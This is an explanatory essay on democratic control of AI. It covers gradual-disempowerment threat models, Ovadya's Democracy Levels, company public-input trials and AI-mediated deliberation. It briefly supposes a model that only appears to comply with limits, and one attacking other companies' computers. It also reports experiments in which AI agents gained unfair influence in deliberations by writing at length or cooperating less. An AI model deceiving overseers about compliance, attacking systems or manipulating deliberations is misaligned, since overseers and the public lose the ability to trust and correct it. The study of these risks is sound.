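### Safety researchers who share Ovadya's concern

Safety researchers and advocates of democracy partly agree in this dispute. Ovadya calls the technical challenges significant, and in his post he asks for "joint" alignment, not a replacement for technical work. Several people who have worked on technical safety think that work could succeed and still leave humanity without power.

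Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed version of this argument. They say that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and even a dictator needs people to staff his police.

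If AI can do people's work more cheaply, companies and governments will come under pressure to use it, and those that refuse will lose out to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that are funded by oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. People could still vote, but officials would increasingly rely on AI to write and carry out laws that few people understand.

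Even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, operators responding to competition could together produce a world that hardly anyone would choose. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient".

Krueger, one of the co-authors, illustrates the point with two hypothetical cases. In the first, everyone wakes up tomorrow a thousand times smarter, and existing laws and norms probably fail as people begin exploiting flaws they had been too limited to find. In the second, only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wakes up a million times smarter. Aligning AI with its users resembles the first case and risks something like anarchy, while aligning it with its developers resembles the second and risks extreme concentration of power. These outcomes are very close to the two bad paths in Ovadya's 2023 essay, though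 Krueger arrives at them from within alignment research.

Krueger also argues that partial success could be dangerous. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, a system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy. A company might then keep a billion dollars in profit from a system while exposing the whole world to a one-in-a-million chance that the system kills everyone.

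Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, has made similar arguments since at least 2020, when he and Krueger urged colleagues to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting. In later work with Stuart Russell, he described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with each other and gradually lose any commercial reason to protect human well-being. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of an "additional 50% chance" that people gradually hand over control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and once led Anthropic's alignment evaluations team, puts the chance of losing almost everything he values by 2100 at 70–80%. Both estimates are personal judgements about an unprecedented situation, so they are a better guide to the two men's level of worry than to the likelihood of these outcomes.

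In an interview recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin put to Duvenaud the objection that if people own the AI systems, the profits will make them richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Owners who neither produce anything nor understand the economy might not keep their property rights for long. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small share forever. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give institutions time to adapt.

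Kulveit and colleagues partly support Ovadya's remedy too. They call for "faster, more representative, and more robust democratic processes", which is close to his foundation's mission. But they doubt that more public control is always better. If AI comes to shape what people believe and want, a state that follows its citizens more closely will also be more influenced by AI. Ovadya's assemblies might resist this better than a referendum would, because members spend days with experts and each other, but members would still bring beliefs they had formed beforehand.

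### What would settle the disagreement

People disagree about whether institutions must change before researchers solve alignment or can change afterwards. Someone who favours technical work can hope that aligned AI will help people repair their institutions. Duvenaud thinks this could be too late, and wants better governance, forecasting and coordination before people lose their de facto power. Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, suggests making civilisation better at collective decisions as an alternative to aiming for aligned superintelligence. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* argues that solving intent alignment first could make societal alignment harder.

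The best evidence would be how ordinary people's influence changes as AI takes over more work. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, its share of major corporate decisions, and how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. If labour's share of income fell steeply in some countries but their governments remained just as responsive to voters, reform could probably wait, but it could not wait if responsiveness fell too. Oil states offer an early hint. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive this kind of wealth if they are already in place.

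People also disagree about whether a few leading developers can maintain a safety standard. Gleave argues in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that the world is only as safe as its least safe model, and that frontier developers now span several nations. He wants a technical solution, with safety methods so good that they give developers a competitive advantage, while Ovadya wants to change the incentives. One test is whether companies a few months behind the leaders adopt unprofitable safeguards when no law or customer forces them to. If they do, the synthetic media precedent is misleading, but if they adopt only profitable ones, Ovadya is right that the rest require different incentives. The least safe model would also matter less than Gleave fears if defenders with the best models could contain the harm from weaker, less safe ones.

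The last question is where an additional researcher or dollar would do the most good. Duvenaud calls research on losing control of AI "massively underinvested in", and thinks work on aligning civilisation is even more so, but also much harder to make progress on. He considers work on designing institutions with AI as a tool and the whole future at stake neglected, though he adds that better institutions in general are hardly a neglected cause, since nobody opposes them.

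For many individuals the choice is easier than this suggests. A specialist in the inner workings of neural networks would probably make a mediocre organiser of citizens' assemblies, and Ovadya would gain little by retraining as a technical researcher. The disagreement matters more for funders and for people who could do either kind of work. They should ask how much alignment research an additional person now adds. Around the release of Opus 4.5, Leike's fellow alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. If AI takes over most of the research, computing power and time may become scarcer than people, and money spent on slowing a race could do more for alignment than another salary. On the institutional side, funders would need at least one case of a public process making an AI company do something costly that it would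 not otherwise have done.

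## Whether public deliberation can handle AI safety decisions

None of the best-known trials of public input at AI companies provides such a case, and there are good reasons to doubt that safety decisions will provide one. Suppose a company is deciding whether its new model makes it too easy to grow a dangerous virus. The evidence is technical, and some of it has to stay secret because a full account of how the model helped would also help an attacker. A rival may be about to launch, so the company wants an answer within days. A randomly chosen panel would need much longer to learn the subject, and the company could ignore its advice and release the model anyway.

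Ovadya gives his fullest answer in *Democratic AI is Possible*, a 2025 paper he and thirteen co-authors published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They accept that non-experts shouldn't make technical decisions, any more than they should diagnose patients. But they argue that many choices about AI are really about values, and that citizens' assemblies have reached informed decisions on similarly complex problems with expert help.

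Deciding whether to release a model involves both technical questions and value judgments. Specialists can measure how much a model helps someone grow a virus, but they have no special authority on how much help is too much, given what the same model could do for medicine. The two questions aren't fully separate, since nobody can set a sensible limit without knowing how wrong the measurement might be. Still, a patient choosing between two treatments faces much the same problem, and her doctors explain the odds without making the choice for her.

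### The six Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework grades how much of a decision a unilateral authority has handed to a democratic process, from L0 to L5. They use "unilateral authority" to mean a body, such as a company, that can make decisions within its domain without a meaningful check. They took the idea for the levels partly from those for self-driving cars, where control also passes in steps from a driver to a new system.

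In the virus example, the company might give one group of novices its model and another only a search engine, then compare what share of each group can write a workable laboratory plan. The release threshold is the largest increase with the model that the company will tolerate, say five percentage points. The levels differ in who sets this threshold and how.

| Level | What the company hands over | How the release threshold is set |
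|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Executives choose five points and can change it on the eve of a launch. |
| L1 | A chance to advise | The company asks an assembly a question of its own choosing and interprets the answer as it likes. |
| L2 | The wording of the decision | The assembly writes the rule itself, such as "no release above two points". The rule takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under criteria or a procedure it fixed beforehand. |
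| L3 | The decision | The company has no veto. The rule stands unless a procedure agreed in advance finds it infeasible. |
| L4 | Control over when to ask | The company commits in advance to start a binding assembly whenever a model meets some condition, such as a record score on the virus test. |
| L5 | The rules of the process | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when to review the threshold and how to run the assemblies. |

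The step from L1 to L2 probably matters most for safety. A company at L1 can ignore an assembly without explaining itself, while at L2 it has to commit beforehand to how it could refuse. Much depends on the wording of that commitment, because a company that reserves the right to veto any rule that would harm its competitive position keeps nearly all its power.

A company can put different decisions at different levels, and it can make a decision binding for a limited time, such as two years. It could presumably let an assembly tighten a threshold but not loosen it, which would address the fear that the assembly might accept more risk than the company's own experts would.

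### When a binding decision is dangerous

Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend L5 for everything. They warn that a company that moves up the levels with a defective process could bind itself to a bad decision. An assembly that never heard about the weaknesses of the virus test might choose a limit that looks strict but stops nothing. If most of the people who accepted the invitation were AI enthusiasts, the result wouldn't represent everyone else. A company planning a launch also has a motive to pick friendly experts. Somebody can still catch these mistakes while the assembly only advises, but not once its decisions are binding.

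They therefore judge the quality of a process separately from its power. They ask, among other things, whether its members are representative and informed, whether it can withstand manipulation and whether outsiders can check it. They also ask whether the company can bind itself, legally and technically, and whether the public accepts the process as legitimate.

Their worked example is a British assembly on the risks of AI persuasion, in which 100 people chosen by lottery deliberate for 60 hours over six full days and four evenings. They expect that some members would still feel rushed and understand the material unevenly. Officials would have to interpret the recommendations, and the government would promise only to respond in public. This counts as L1 under the framework, because an L2 decision has to be ready to implement. Even a well-run assembly of the usual kind, with generous time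 to deliberate, would therefore not yet be fit to set a release threshold.

### What the companies' trials changed

Anthropic ran its trial in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and asked them to propose rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and rules that this kind of training couldn't enforce, such as one requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

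The researchers then looked for statements that people with different opinions agreed on. Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers multiplied the estimated chance of agreement in one group by the chance in the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in one group but only half of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.5, so a majority couldn't simply outvote a minority.

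The surviving statements made up a "public constitution" with 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution for Claude. About half the ideas appeared in both. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, and the model trained on the public version showed less bias in all nine social categories they tested. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless.

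The trial showed that public principles can change a model, but it had much less effect on Anthropic's decisions. Ovadya and colleagues, who place the trial at about L1, report that one of the public clauses was later used in training a deployed model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and far longer document, which *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that the 79-page document never mentions the experiment and uses none of its lessons. The second objection may be too harsh, since a company can use a finding without citing it, but Anthropic didn't give the public a formal part in the new text. The document's web page, *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic), credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond", but invited contributors are not a representative sample of the public.

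Anthropic has since gathered opinions on a much larger scale. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. The respondents were existing users who chose to take part, and they had no decision to make. The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 trial, makes the strongest claim of influence on safety. It says in *Democracy and AI* that its evaluations of AI models affected safety decisions and release planning in 2025. If so, public-minded testing has reached the right part of the process, although designing a test is different from deciding what score is good enough.

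Meta has given its Oversight Board more power than its Community Forums on AI. The Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but Meta didn't design it to be representative. The forums are meant to be representative, but they only inform Meta's policies and products, so they are at L1. (Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta.) The company had also used deliberative polls to help it write rules on bullying and harassment in virtual reality.

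OpenAI, which Ovadya advised on public participation, set up a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. Grants can help develop methods and train people that a company will need later, but they don't commit the company to using either.

Later trials involved more deliberation than Anthropic's voting exercise. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an Industry-Wide Forum on how companies should develop and deploy AI agents. Stanford says they received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups. A month earlier, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado had discussed a Colorado law on AI, and the organisers compared the results with control groups. But according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, this law covers algorithms that make decisions about people,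 not generative AI.

None of these trials is known to have asked the public how much catastrophic risk to accept. Anthropic's participants did endorse a rule against letting humans come to harm, borrowed from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But a rule for a chatbot's answers is very little help in deciding when to release a dangerous model. Chatbot behavior is also an easier subject, because the company can correct a bad rule in the next version.

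### Safety specifications at ARIA

Ovadya's project for *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme on mathematical guarantees, comes closer to a real safety decision. ARIA (2024) called for proposals on how diverse groups could "collectively deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds for AI". An assembly would set the limits, and engineers would prove that a system stays within them.

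An assembly on the electricity grid, for example, might agree that hospitals should almost never lose power. Specialists would have to turn this into something software can check, perhaps that the chance of a hospital going without power for more than ten minutes stays below one in 10,000 a year. The members would then need to say whether that is what they meant. In Anthropic's trial, the researchers similarly reworded "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful", but little was at stake in that wording. On the grid, changing ten minutes to an hour could lead to deaths, and whoever made the change could still claim to honour "almost never".

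If it worked, this would stop companies from ignoring an assembly's recommendations, as they can with an ordinary report. An operator whose system runs only with a valid proof can't quietly depart from the specification. In the language of the Democracy Levels, the operator would have a technical means of binding itself. However, the method is better suited to preventing power cuts than to preventing the misuse of pathogens, because it is much harder to write a formula for "gives no real help to someone making a weapon".

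The programme has also moved away from these questions. In May 2026, after frontier AI had advanced faster than it projected, ARIA revised its plans to focus on tools for mathematical proof and on cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, whom Ovadya and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, has replaced David Dalrymple as programme director, and he is now a technical adviser. ARIA said at the handover that it would not change contracts in the area that includes Ovadya's team, so the work probably continues. But ARIA's current description of the programme does not mention deliberation, and no results from his project appear to be public.

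### Can AI make deliberation fast enough?

Public consultation can be extremely slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of American kidney transplants, where patients, doctors and the public helped write a fairer rule for allocating organs. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

Their proposed remedy is the Habermas Machine, a system developed at Google DeepMind that helps a group find common ground. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to pick a winner, as in a ranked-choice election. People then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. A round took about 15 minutes.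 Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided than before.

That saves time on finding wording people can agree on, but Ovadya and colleagues note in their assessment of the system that it does little to inform participants. It doesn't teach them what a virus test measures, for example. Since learning is a large part of any deliberation on AI safety, the machine would probably save less time in deliberating on a release threshold than on the voting age.

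Haste is also risky. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) warns that AI summaries tend to lose unusual views. If 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them raise a problem in one immigrant neighbourhood, the summary may fold their point into a vague category or drop it. With catastrophic risk, the unusual comment could be the important one, such as a virologist's warning about a gap in the tests. Weinberg would bar any tool from public use if independent testing showed that it was worse than human summarisers at protecting dissent.

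Deliberating early is a better way to handle urgency. At L4, a company can agree in advance what will trigger an assembly and how quickly it must report, so the threshold is already in place when a launch approaches. For true emergencies, Ovadya and colleagues' guidance suggests a lower level. If a model is attacking other companies' computers, staff should shut it down and let the public review the rules afterwards.

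### Secret evidence and manipulation

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because an assembly can't weigh test results that its members aren't allowed to see. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) suggest having AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. An agent could interview someone about her values and then represent her in a discussion of confidential or very technical material.

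In one experiment, 746 Americans helped divide budgets between AI safety priorities using three methods. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system took their views and wrote the policy alone. They thought being represented by an agent was about as fair as taking part directly. These results are encouraging for ordinary questions, but the experiment involved no confidential evidence. If a company supplied both the agents and the confidential evidence, the public would have to trust the company's account of the discussion. Letting a few assembly members see the evidence under a duty of confidentiality would be slower but easier to trust.

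Agents also create new ways to cheat. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 deliberations with simulated people and found that an agent got more of what its owner wanted when the owner told it to write at length or to cooperate less. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four rival models. Someone who knew these tricks, or could pay for a better agent, would have an unfair advantage. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Limiting how often each agent may speak could help, but Anthis and colleagues haven't tested this.

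### Critics and public relations

Ovadya and colleagues also reply to people who think the drawbacks of democratic control are too great. Some of these critics want companies to serve only their shareholders. Ovadya and colleagues respond that profit serves society only when companies bear the costs they impose on others, which generally takes government action. Other critics fear that democracies would fall behind their rivals in the AI race. They answer that democratic control puts into practice the values the race is supposed to protect, but this will not reassure people who expect the winner to set the terms for everyone else.

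An appendix adds replies about expertise, people being too busy to take part, and other theories of democracy. None answers alignment researchers, who could object that a limit set by an assembly is worthless if a model only appears to comply. Ovadya and colleagues could accept this objection without giving up their position, since they call democratic AI necessary "though insufficient". But they haven't explained what an assembly should do when the experts can't trust their own measurements.

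The suspicion that all this is public relations is justified as long as companies stay at L1. Outsiders can use the levels to expose exaggerated claims, but exposure may not be enough. Abiri argues that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient, and cites OpenAI, which announced personalised ads in January 2026 after its chief executive had called advertising a last resort.

Governments can also override a company that keeps its word. By Abiri's account, the US Defense Department demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes in February 2026, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk. Claude's constitution had no role in the dispute, because Anthropic doesn't apply it to military models. An assembly with binding power over Anthropic could not have stopped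 the department.

A company wanting to dispel the suspicion could start with one threshold, for help with biological weapons. It could let an assembly write the limit at L2, publish the only grounds on which it would veto the result, and keep to this arrangement for two years. If the limit then delayed a launch that the company's own rules would have allowed, funders would have the example they lack.
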